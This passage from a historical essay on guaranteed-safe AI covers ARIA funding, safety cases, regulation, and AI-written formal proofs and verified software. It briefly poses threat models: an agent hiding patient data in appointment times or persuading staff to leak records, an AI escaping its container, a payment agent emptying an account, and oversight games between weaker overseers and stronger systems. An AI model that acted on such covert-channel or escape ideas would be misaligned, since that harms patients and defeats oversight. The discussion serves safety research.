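Having one large funder made it possible to coordinate the research. ARIA asked its theory teams to work towards a single dissertation-length document defining common languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Several separate donors would have found it hard to ask that of at least 18 teams in several countries.

It also gave one programme's preferences great influence over which mathematics was funded. At least six of the first 18 theory projects on ARIA's list have category theory in their titles. This branch of mathematics studies how structures fit together, so it suits a programme that wants to combine models from different fields. But it is quite different from the automated solvers and proof assistants that Clark Barrett, Jason Gross and others used. A different programme director might have funded much more work with those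 tools and much less category theory.

The drawback became clear with the £18 million award. Full proposals were due on 1 October 2025, and Dalrymple announced the change of direction in November. The teams had spent months preparing their bids, and no other funder in the table could easily have funded them instead. The award was about $23 million, more than four times the total SFF listed under the wide definition over four years.

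Private donors offered few alternatives. Dougherty titled the funding section of the July 2024 newsletter "Funding opportunities (jk)" because ARIA was closed to applications and SFF's deadline had passed. Manifund had only about $1 million left for all AI projects.

Donors' interests probably also influenced which parts of the agenda made progress. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Tallinn's priorities include safety specifications for AI and controls built into hardware, the areas where Atlas and the hardware projects found support. Apart from grants to Topos, SFF's list shows much less money for the world models that the position paper depends on. Most of the funding for those was left to ARIA.

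With its latest call, open since 4 September 2026, ARIA is steering researchers toward cybersecurity. It pays teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each system they finish. A theorist who spent 2024 defining a language for world models would need quite different skills, or new partners, to win this money. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way and may fund none in a given round. Applicants who meet the 31 October deadline should hear by 30 November.

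## 2023 to 2026: safety institutes, regulators and the demand for guarantees

Like ARIA, the UK AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, took an interest in GSAI. (It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.) In September 2024, Dougherty's newsletter, *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, reported that the institute had named GSAI as an area it wanted to do more in. The institute was hiring for a team to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It wanted technical staff partly so that the team could run the experiments its arguments depended on.

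A job advertisement is weak evidence of commitment, but the pairing with safety cases made sense because a safety case can combine a proof with other kinds of evidence. British regulators have also long required safety cases for offshore oil platforms and nuclear plants.

### A proof inside a safety case

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to arrange appointments for three months. The agent can read patients' records, and the hospital will accept at most a 0.5% chance that any record gets out. Between the agent and the outside world, engineers place a gateway, a program that releases only messages containing a date, a time and a clinic code, and only to listed addresses. The safety case rests on five claims. The numbers in this example are invented.

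| Claim | Evidence | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| All the agent's messages go through the gateway | Inspection of the network | 0.02% |
| The gateway program enforces the format and the address list | Tests, or a formal proof | 0.20% with tests, almost 0 with a proof |
| Messages in that format can't reveal a record | Expert review and red-teaming | 0.05% |
| The hospital runs the same program that the engineers checked, on working hardware | Installation records and hardware tests | 0.01% |
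| The agent can't persuade staff to send a record themselves | Exercises with staff | 0.30% |

If all five claims are true, no record gets out. By the union bound, the chance of a leak is therefore at most the sum of the last column. With tests alone the total is 0.58%, which is over the hospital's limit. The proof brings it down to 0.38%, so the hospital can go ahead.

The proof is decisive here, but almost all the remaining risk comes from claims it doesn't address. Staff account for nearly four-fifths of the remaining risk, and further work on the gateway program would not reduce that part. The third claim also needs human judgement, because the agent could encode part of a record in its choice of appointment times.

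*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification as one type of evidence, alongside others such as structured expert judgement. Reviewers should check that the proof is sound, the tools are fit for purpose, the verified model matches the real system, the proof covers the critical properties, and every assumption can be traced. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats such limits on a proof as the conditions that make it meaningful, rather than as weaknesses.

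One commenter quoted in Dougherty's newsletter suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how much researchers shrank the assumptions. A count alone would be misleading, because in the hospital, removing the assumption about hardware would lower the total by only 0.01 percentage points, while removing the one about staff would lower it by 0.30.

### Verified infrastructure

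The institute later turned its attention to ordinary software. In June 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of verified machine-learning infrastructure, co-written by Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a public discussion page about the study, it examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. Alongside the study, Irving called for ambitious software verification.

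The survey by O'Brien and colleagues asked a small panel of experts to rate the importance and tractability of research areas, so its rankings are fragile. Evaluating AI's cyber capabilities, whose importance was rated by four people, scored 19.13 overall. Overseeing AI agents, which nine people rated, scored 19.70. If just one of the four had rated the importance of cyber evaluations one point higher, their score would have risen to 20.19, putting them ahead of agent oversight. A panel of this size can identify promising work, but small differences between its ratings mean little.

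*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that verifying even part of the infrastructure would leave an AI agent fewer ways to attack it, and that AI coding agents could make such verification affordable. By October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) had reported proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

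One target is the software that runs a model and returns its replies. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project funded by ARIA's programme that aims to build such software with machine-checked proofs. Many customers' requests share the same chips, so a fault in this software might let one customer see another's data or an attacker stop the service for everyone.

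This software also has an unusually clear specification, because mathematicians can write down exactly how a language model calculates the next token from its weights and the preceding tokens. Engineers therefore don't need a model of human behaviour to say what correct software would do. But if the weights produce dangerous advice, correct software will still output it.

Software verification can prove that only authorised staff can read a model's weights, but, as Dougherty pointed out in 2024, it can't prove which of them might fall for a phishing email or accept a bribe. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) therefore proposes combining several defences against hostile states: separate zones within the data centre, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and formally verified protocols for communication between zones.

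### Who should have to prove what

All of this work is voluntary. Several members of the coalition also wanted governments to make developers show that their systems were safe before using them. This requirement matters most when the evidence is unclear, because uncertainty then favours delay, rather than release as it would if a regulator had to prove that a system was dangerous.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should have to show that risks stay within acceptable limits, because testers can easily miss problems and governments may not be able to build up enough expertise quickly. Developers would do this by presenting safety cases, as companies do in aviation and for medical devices. A safety case can rest on tests and expert judgement, so a developer could meet this demand without a formal proof.

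The position paper, published the same month, also puts the burden on developers but sets a higher standard of evidence, a quantitative guarantee. Regulators would then need staff able to judge the world model behind that guarantee.

Russell had proposed a different route to a US Senate committee in July 2023. He wanted regulators to remove a system from the market if it crossed certain lines, such as by helping terrorists build biological weapons. He said that developers might call such behaviour too difficult to prevent, but that this was no excuse. In the longer term he expected researchers to develop provably safe AI, which governments could then require, but the immediate rules would not depend on a proof method that didn't exist.

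In May 2025, Tegmark urged companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced AI. He called this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to the writer Pearl Buck's 1959 account of her interview with Compton, he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the odds of it destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower.

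A strict requirement for guarantees would effectively ban general-purpose models until someone could meet it. Russell responds that a developer who can't show a dangerous product is safe has no right to sell it. People who think current models do more good than harm will consider that too great a loss. A regulator could instead require proofs only for parts with a clear specification, such as the hospital's gateway, and accept weaker evidence elsewhere. Developers could meet that requirement sooner, but it would give up the overall guarantee that made GSAI distinctive.

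### Numbers from aviation and nuclear power

In aviation, the best-known limit is that each kind of catastrophic system failure on a large airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. European guidance explains where the figure came from:

- Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours.
- Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours.
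- Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally between them, giving one in a billion for each.

According to the guidance, the figure of 100 was arbitrary, but engineers can still calculate whether a design meets the limit. They know how often pumps and sensors fail, and can work out how often a particular combination will fail together.

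Software is an exception even here, because there is no accepted way to calculate the probability that a program contains a fatal mistake. Aviation regulators instead require stricter development and checking for more critical programs. Since 2011, the industry's standards have also let companies replace some tests with formal proofs.

Nuclear regulators use a similar approach. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Analysts estimate the risk by following sequences of failures. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators then all fail one time in 1,000, and engineers fail to restore power in time in one of every ten such cases. This sequence leads to core damage with a frequency of:

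0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 per year, or once in 200,000 years

Analysts add up the probabilities of all the accident sequences they can identify. The method depends on decades of records, and it underestimates the danger if analysts overlook a sequence or a single cause of several failures, such as a flood that disables every generator.

Setting a limit on failures for a general-purpose AI model would first require choosing a harm and a unit of use. Suppose the harm is giving somebody decisive help with a mass-casualty weapon, the unit is a conversation, and people have a billion conversations with the model each week. A limit of one failure in a billion conversations would permit an average of one failure a week. To keep the chance of any failure in a year to about one in 1,000, the limit would have to be about one in 50 trillion conversations. Showing by testing, with 95% confidence,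 that the model meets this limit would take about 150 trillion conversations without a failure, or about 3,000 years of use at the normal rate.

Even that calculation assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. The US Department of Defense (2025) warns in its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems that it is hard to generalise from particular tests, partly because these systems are sensitive to small changes in input and developers alter them quickly. Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately and can share any that work, so failures won't arrive at a steady random rate.

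An analyst could instead follow the nuclear method and multiply the chances that somebody seeks dangerous help, that the model provides it, that every filter misses it, and that the person succeeds. Developers can estimate how often their filters miss known attacks, but no long records exist for the other steps, and a new model may make the old figures obsolete within months.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), Tegmark and three students tried to measure one part of his Compton constant. They treated the oversight of AI as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and used Elo ratings, the scale that ranks chess players. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player would be expected to score about ten times as much as the weaker, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate but only about 9% of the time in a war game.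 Turning these measurements into a probability of disaster requires deciding which game the real situation resembles.

Analysts can calculate a defensible number for some components of an AI system, but they can only guess at one for the whole system. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) proposes a research agenda for bringing machine learning and safety engineering together.

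### What governments actually require

No law in force in late 2026 appears to require a formal safety guarantee for a general-purpose AI model. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce systemic risks. Developers who follow the accompanying voluntary code of practice estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words instead of numbers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

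American legislators have also turned to audits. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft federal bill that would make developers hire licensed "independent verification organizations". The organizations would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate to prevent catastrophes, whereas auditors under an Illinois bill, SB 315, would check only whether the company was following its own framework. "Verification" in the federal bill means an expert inspection and doesn't require a mathematical proof. The draft didn't force companies to follow the auditors' advice, although a congressional aide said a later version would.

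The US government has sometimes controlled model releases without a clear standard. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 while officials approved access customer by customer. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, welcomed the intervention but noted that the government had not defined what made a model safe to release. Without such a definition, a regulator would have no threshold to compare a guarantee against, even if a developer offered one.

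Requirements for formal proof do exist for narrower products. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, requires a formally verified design at its highest level, EAL7. Vendors or their customers choose which level to aim for, and very few products reach the top. The scheme shows that officials can include proof in a certification standard when a product has a limited function and its security can be specified.

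American defence and energy agencies are interested in extending this kind of work. Shull's *Provable Security* (2026) describes the US defence department's effort to develop a strategy for adopting formal methods. In August 2026, experts met at a workshop to discuss formal methods for national security systems and critical infrastructure that use AI. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) describes the hope that such methods could provide "guaranteed boundaries" on unpredictable AI. These plans and discussions impose no duty on AI companies.

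In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls on the government to go further and support public, standardised testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. Taylor established the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, but now runs the company Axiomatic AI and may have a commercial interest in the proposal. Other official advice is less supportive of guarantees. NIST, the centre's parent agency, presents Vassilev's proof about guardrails as a reason to keep monitoring and updating AI systems after release.

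International bodies have not demanded proofs either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devotes a section to verification, but it is a non-binding list of research priorities. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, noted in its interim edition of May 2024 that methods for general-purpose AI lacked the quantitative risk estimates and guarantees available in other safety-critical fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not endorse any particular regulatory approach, so it does not support making guarantees compulsory.

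Proofs might still help with the audits that governments prefer. An auditor who has tested one model can't easily tell whether the company is serving the same model to the public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that addresses this problem. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them, and can then prove that a particular reply came from those weights. In trials on a 400-billion-parameter model, checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds.

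Producing the proofs takes much more computation, with an overhead of about 72 times per chip compared with running the model normally. But an auditor wouldn't need a proof for every reply. Suppose a company secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, and the auditor later demands proofs for 1,000 replies picked at random. The chance that the sample misses every substitution is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Anthropic's team doesn't promise that its paper, formal protocol and running code all match, so someone would have to check that before a regulator relied on the system. A valid proof would establish only which model gave the reply, so the auditor would still have to judge whether that model is safe.

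## 2025 to 2026: AI-written proofs and the turn to verified software

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to become good at finding proofs. A year later, the position paper expressed hope that AI would take over the skilled labour that made verification slow. By the end of 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs millions of lines long, including proofs about widely used software.

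### The forecast about proofs

According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Anthropic's then-new coding agent, Claude Code, could complete many complex steps in a proof assistant but still needed a human "project manager". In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream, partly because a proof checker catches the model's mistakes.

In late 2026 Claude produced the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof for human readers in 1995, and mathematicians expected to spend years putting it into Lean. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, with a researcher occasionally telling them what to work on next. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and generated about six billion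 tokens, which would cost $150,000 at an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a check for this would have rejected Trail of Bits' bogus proof of the same theorem. A separate tool confirmed that Claude had proved the right statement.

The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which, so each agent could work on a small piece. The final proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems, averaging about 440 lines each. Tegmark and Omohundro had argued that splitting a proof makes the search far easier, provided somebody can guess the halfway points. Claude followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, in which mathematicians had already found many of these points.

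Finding a new proof is harder. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes one mathematician who thought the proof was very likely right but did not yet understand it.

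The coalition's forecast about proofs was therefore correct, though the Fermat proof came from a general-purpose model rather than the specialised machine learning ARIA had planned to fund. Its accuracy does little to settle the coalition's dispute with its critics, because Andrew Dickson's doubts were about modelling the world, and a proof in pure mathematics has no bearing on that.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

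Google's OSS-Fuzz project continuously runs fuzz tests on open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes a block of bytes to part of a library, such as an image decoder. The fuzzer reports any input that makes the code fail. Somebody has already decided which code to test and what counts as a failure, which is most of the work of writing a specification. But a fuzzer can't rule out failures on inputs it hasn't tried.

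In October 2026 Anthropic published a study with Theorem, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal's company, that extended such tests to every input up to a certain size. The method had four steps:

1. Claude restated the expected result of an existing fuzz test as a mathematical property of the compiled program, the machine instructions that a processor runs.
2. Claude wrote a proof of that property.
3. Rocq's kernel checked the proof.
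4. Where Claude found a bug, it patched the code and wrote a new proof for the patched version.

Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property, which for each entry point amounts to this:

When the compiled program runs on the modelled RISC-V processor and Linux system with a fixed amount of memory, it exits normally for every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

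A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and an assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if something has gone wrong. The number of possible inputs smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all.

The property doesn't require the program to give the right answer. A decompressor that produced the same output for every file would satisfy it, as long as it never crashed. The theorem also doesn't show whether one of Claude's patches fixed a crash by rejecting files that the library should accept.

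### The bugs, the volume and the cost

Attempting a proof can reveal bugs because the proof fails where the code is wrong. Suppose a decompressor keeps a count of the free bytes left in its output area and subtracts the length of each block it writes. If three bytes are left and a malformed file specifies a five-byte block, the result should be −2, but a 32-bit counter that can't hold negative numbers wraps round to 4,294,967,294. The program then continues as if it had about four gigabytes left and overwrites other data. To prove that every write stays inside the output area, Claude has to prove that no block is longer than the space left, which it can't do because nothing in the code ensures this.

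RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that Claude found a bug of this general kind and puts the total number of bugs in the hundreds. Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than two gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers rarely try such large inputs because each one takes long to run. Claude also found a flaw in libexpat, a popular program for reading XML files, and an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order in which a program used its files.

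Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and a billion according to Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Even the lower figure averages about 750,000 lines per entry point. Nobody will read them all, so it matters that Rocq's kernel checks every step.

EconoTimes reports that the project took a few weeks but does not give its cost in money. RBC-Ukraine adds that Anthropic expects verification to become much cheaper as models improve and engineers reuse earlier proofs. Inc. Russia reports that in a smaller project, a university team's AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, while a similar task had previously taken three specialists five months.

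### What the theorems leave out

Anthropic limits its claims to the chosen entry points and the modelled conditions. The programs are self-contained and run in a single thread, meaning that they do one thing at a time. The theorems therefore don't cover bugs that appear only when two threads interfere with each other. They also don't cover bugs that need an input of 70 MB. The total of 239 includes only successes, and Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of some targets for which Claude found no proof.

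A proof about compiled code doesn't have to assume that the compiler translated the program correctly, as proofs about source code usually do. This matters because compilers have bugs. Proofs about compiled code also don't require a mathematical description of each programming language, because compiled programs use the same machine instructions whatever language they were written in. Keles welcomes this approach but points out that users still have to trust the descriptions of the processor and of Linux. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the proved properties instead.

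Most laptops and servers don't use RISC-V processors. Compilers produce different instructions for x86, the more common design, so the proofs don't apply to the versions most people run, although those versions probably share many of the bugs. x86 is also considerably harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering the whole execution of an x86 program under Linux.

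Anthropic has invited outsiders to check the work. Anyone can rerun Rocq on the published proofs, but judging whether the model of Linux is accurate takes expertise and much more time.

### When nobody has written down the rules

The OSS-Fuzz study could define failure as a crash because no program should crash. But many bugs break a rule specific to one program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) calls these logic bugs. For example, a database might return a deleted customer's record without any error. Such rules are often implicit, so a tool that watches for crashes has nothing to detect.

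Anthropic compared four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and tests the guess.
- In informal correctness proofs, it tries to argue that the code is correct and looks for places where the argument fails. No proof assistant checks the argument.
- In fuzzing, the model helps a conventional fuzzer.
- In symbolic execution, it directs a tool that treats inputs as unknowns and works out which values would lead to a given result.

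The researchers used 21 known bugs from four projects, including the database program SQLite. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. In the "blind" trials, the model had to work out the rules the code should follow, and in the "informed" trials, it also received the rule that the bug broke. A bug counted as found if at least one of up to 1,000 inputs from the model made the old and fixed versions behave differently. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports the combined results of three attempts at each bug.

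| Method | Found blind | Found when given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 the model had spotted by reading the code |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Using informal proofs, the model found eight of the 21 bugs before it knew the rule and all 21 afterward. It could evidently reason about the code well enough to find every bug, and had missed 13 because it lacked the rule. This supports the view that specification is now the bottleneck.

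But the informed trials gave the model an unusually helpful specification. Suppose a database should obey 500 rules and a bug breaks one. An engineer writing a specification in advance has to think of all 500, but the model was given the broken rule, which was also a strong hint about where to look. The jump from eight to 21 therefore probably exaggerates how much an ordinary specification would help.

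Memory may have inflated the blind scores as well. Without seeing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024. In blind code review, the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found ten of the 12 bugs that at least one model recalled and five of the nine that no model recalled. Even on those nine, it improved on Claude Opus 4.5, which found one. The models are getting better at inferring rules, so the bottleneck may not last.

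The experiment is also only indirect evidence about verification. A model can find a bug with one input that breaks a rule, but a proof has to cover every input. Every program in the test contained a known bug, so nobody measured how often the model would argue convincingly that faulty code was correct, which is the most dangerous mistake a verifier can make. The results also don't show whether the model could have written the rules in a formal language.

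### Can AI write the specifications?

Other tests evaluated formal specifications directly and gave conflicting results. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a set of programming exercises in Lean. A stricter automatic test accepted 81.3% of the specifications for the error-free part of the benchmark.

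Tolmach and Klaus (2026) are more pessimistic in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in specification being difficult, but they cite academic studies. In one, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that runs on several computers and keeps its copies in agreement using a published method called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across frontier models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for matching the code.

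Another study gave an AI translator a deliberately false step from a calculation: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator wrote the statement in Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is never true and any conclusion follows from it, including 3ˣ⁺² = 51. A proof assistant would therefore accept a proof of the false step.

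These results are compatible if the difficulty depends on whether someone has already described what the program should do. CLEVER's exercises include that description, so the model only has to translate it. Most of Etcd has no such description, so the model has to reconstruct one from a large body of code. The informed and blind trials in Anthropic's experiment differ in the same way.

The Theorem study avoided both problems. Its specifications came from tests that people had already written, and its proofs were about the compiled program, not an AI's version of it. Its proofs are therefore more trustworthy than many AI-written ones, but the method is hard to extend to properties that existing tests don't express. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications may give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc.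 Russia.

### ARIA's second thesis

ARIA had to decide which parts of its programme still made sense once general-purpose models could do much of the work. Nora Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 keeps most of the mathematics of Dalrymple's original but uses it for a different purpose.

| Part of the programme | Under the first thesis | Under the revised thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic aim | Build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers | Dropped in favour of making society more resilient |
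| Specialised machine learning | £18 million award | Dropped, with the money moved to tools |
| Languages for models, specifications and certificates | A main line of research | Kept |
| Tools for writing and checking proofs | Supported human experts working with AI | Expanded for large numbers of AI agents |
| Applications | Physical systems such as electricity grids | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later |

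The award was cancelled because frontier models were progressing faster, and the aim changed because international agreement looked less likely. Neither change was based on a finding that world models don't work, and the programme still funds research on them. Ammann wants one mathematical framework that can describe software, machines and uncertain surroundings together, and her example of a specification is still a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

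The new tools are designed mainly for AI agents. In one proposal, a shared database would accept a theorem only if it came with a valid proof, and each agent would work on its own copy and merge the results later. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions. She therefore also funds ways for a small group of people to audit these, for example by showing the auditors surprising cases that a draft specification permits.

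There are practical reasons to start with cybersecurity. A programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency, had already shown that verified components could survive sustained attacks by experts, including on a crewed helicopter. Verifying large systems used to take too much labour, but AI might remove that obstacle by writing the proofs, at a time when it is also making attacks easier.

Work on electricity grids, transport and medical devices has to wait until the tools mature. ARIA's programme ends in 2027, and in May Ammann was still unsure whether to open another call for applications that year. If she doesn't, someone else may have to carry out much of the harder test.

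In the thesis, Ammann is also cautious about the largest world models. For climate, epidemics and the economy, Ammann says that the aim is not to certify autonomous AI and that researchers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. A climate model can be consistent and still be wrong about clouds. This is a considerable retreat on such problems, because the position paper had listed stabilising the climate among its possible applications.

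### Does verified software count as AI safety?

On one reading, the coalition's programme is being carried out. The October study has all three parts of the GSAI architecture. Its world model describes a RISC-V processor running Linux, its specification requires a normal exit, and its verifier is Rocq's kernel. An untrusted AI did the difficult work, as the position paper proposed. Omohundro had described modest projects as a first stage, and Gross and Agrawal had earlier worked on research that the coalition's newsletter followed closely.

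Secure software also matters for containing a dangerous AI, because the container is partly software. Anthropic's December tests found weaknesses in this kind of code. Informal correctness proofs turned up more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that decides whether certain programs can safely run inside the system's core. Agentic code review found a flaw in Caliptra, a design for a chip's security component, that could let the component run unverified firmware. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on chips that block such firmware. Geoffrey Irving's call for ambitious software verification came from a government AI security institute, so the interest extends beyond the coalition.

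The other reading is that only the least disputed part of the programme is going ahead. Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds always valued formal verification for software. None of the 239 theorems describes what an AI will do. Suppose a company lets an AI agent make payments through banking software that is proven never to crash and to send money only on an authorised user's instructions. The agent is an authorised user, so if it decides to empty the account, the software will make the transfers without violating the proof.

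The second reading fits the evidence better so far. Chip designers follow a published specification of RISC-V, so anyone modeling the processor can start from how it is supposed to behave. Nobody has such a specification for a hospital, a city or a person. Even long proofs about compiled programs are therefore weak evidence that anyone can soon model those things well enough to bound an AI's effects on them. The Etcd result is more discouraging, because the AI could have read every line of Etcd's code.

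The companies' interest doesn't show that they accept the rest of the programme either. Anthropic presented its study as a defence against AI that finds and exploits bugs. Companies that sell AI coding tools also have a commercial reason to want a cheap way to check code.

Verified software still counts as AI safety where the danger comes through a software flaw, such as an AI escaping from its container or a thief copying its weights. How much it helps depends on whether people install it. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the blogger astrangeattractor suggests starting with widely used programs of less than 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for getting the verified versions adopted, and also recommends other defences that could protect larger programs sooner. Verified software offers little protection against an AI that causes harm through actions it has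 permission to take, unless someone can also specify which of those actions are acceptable.
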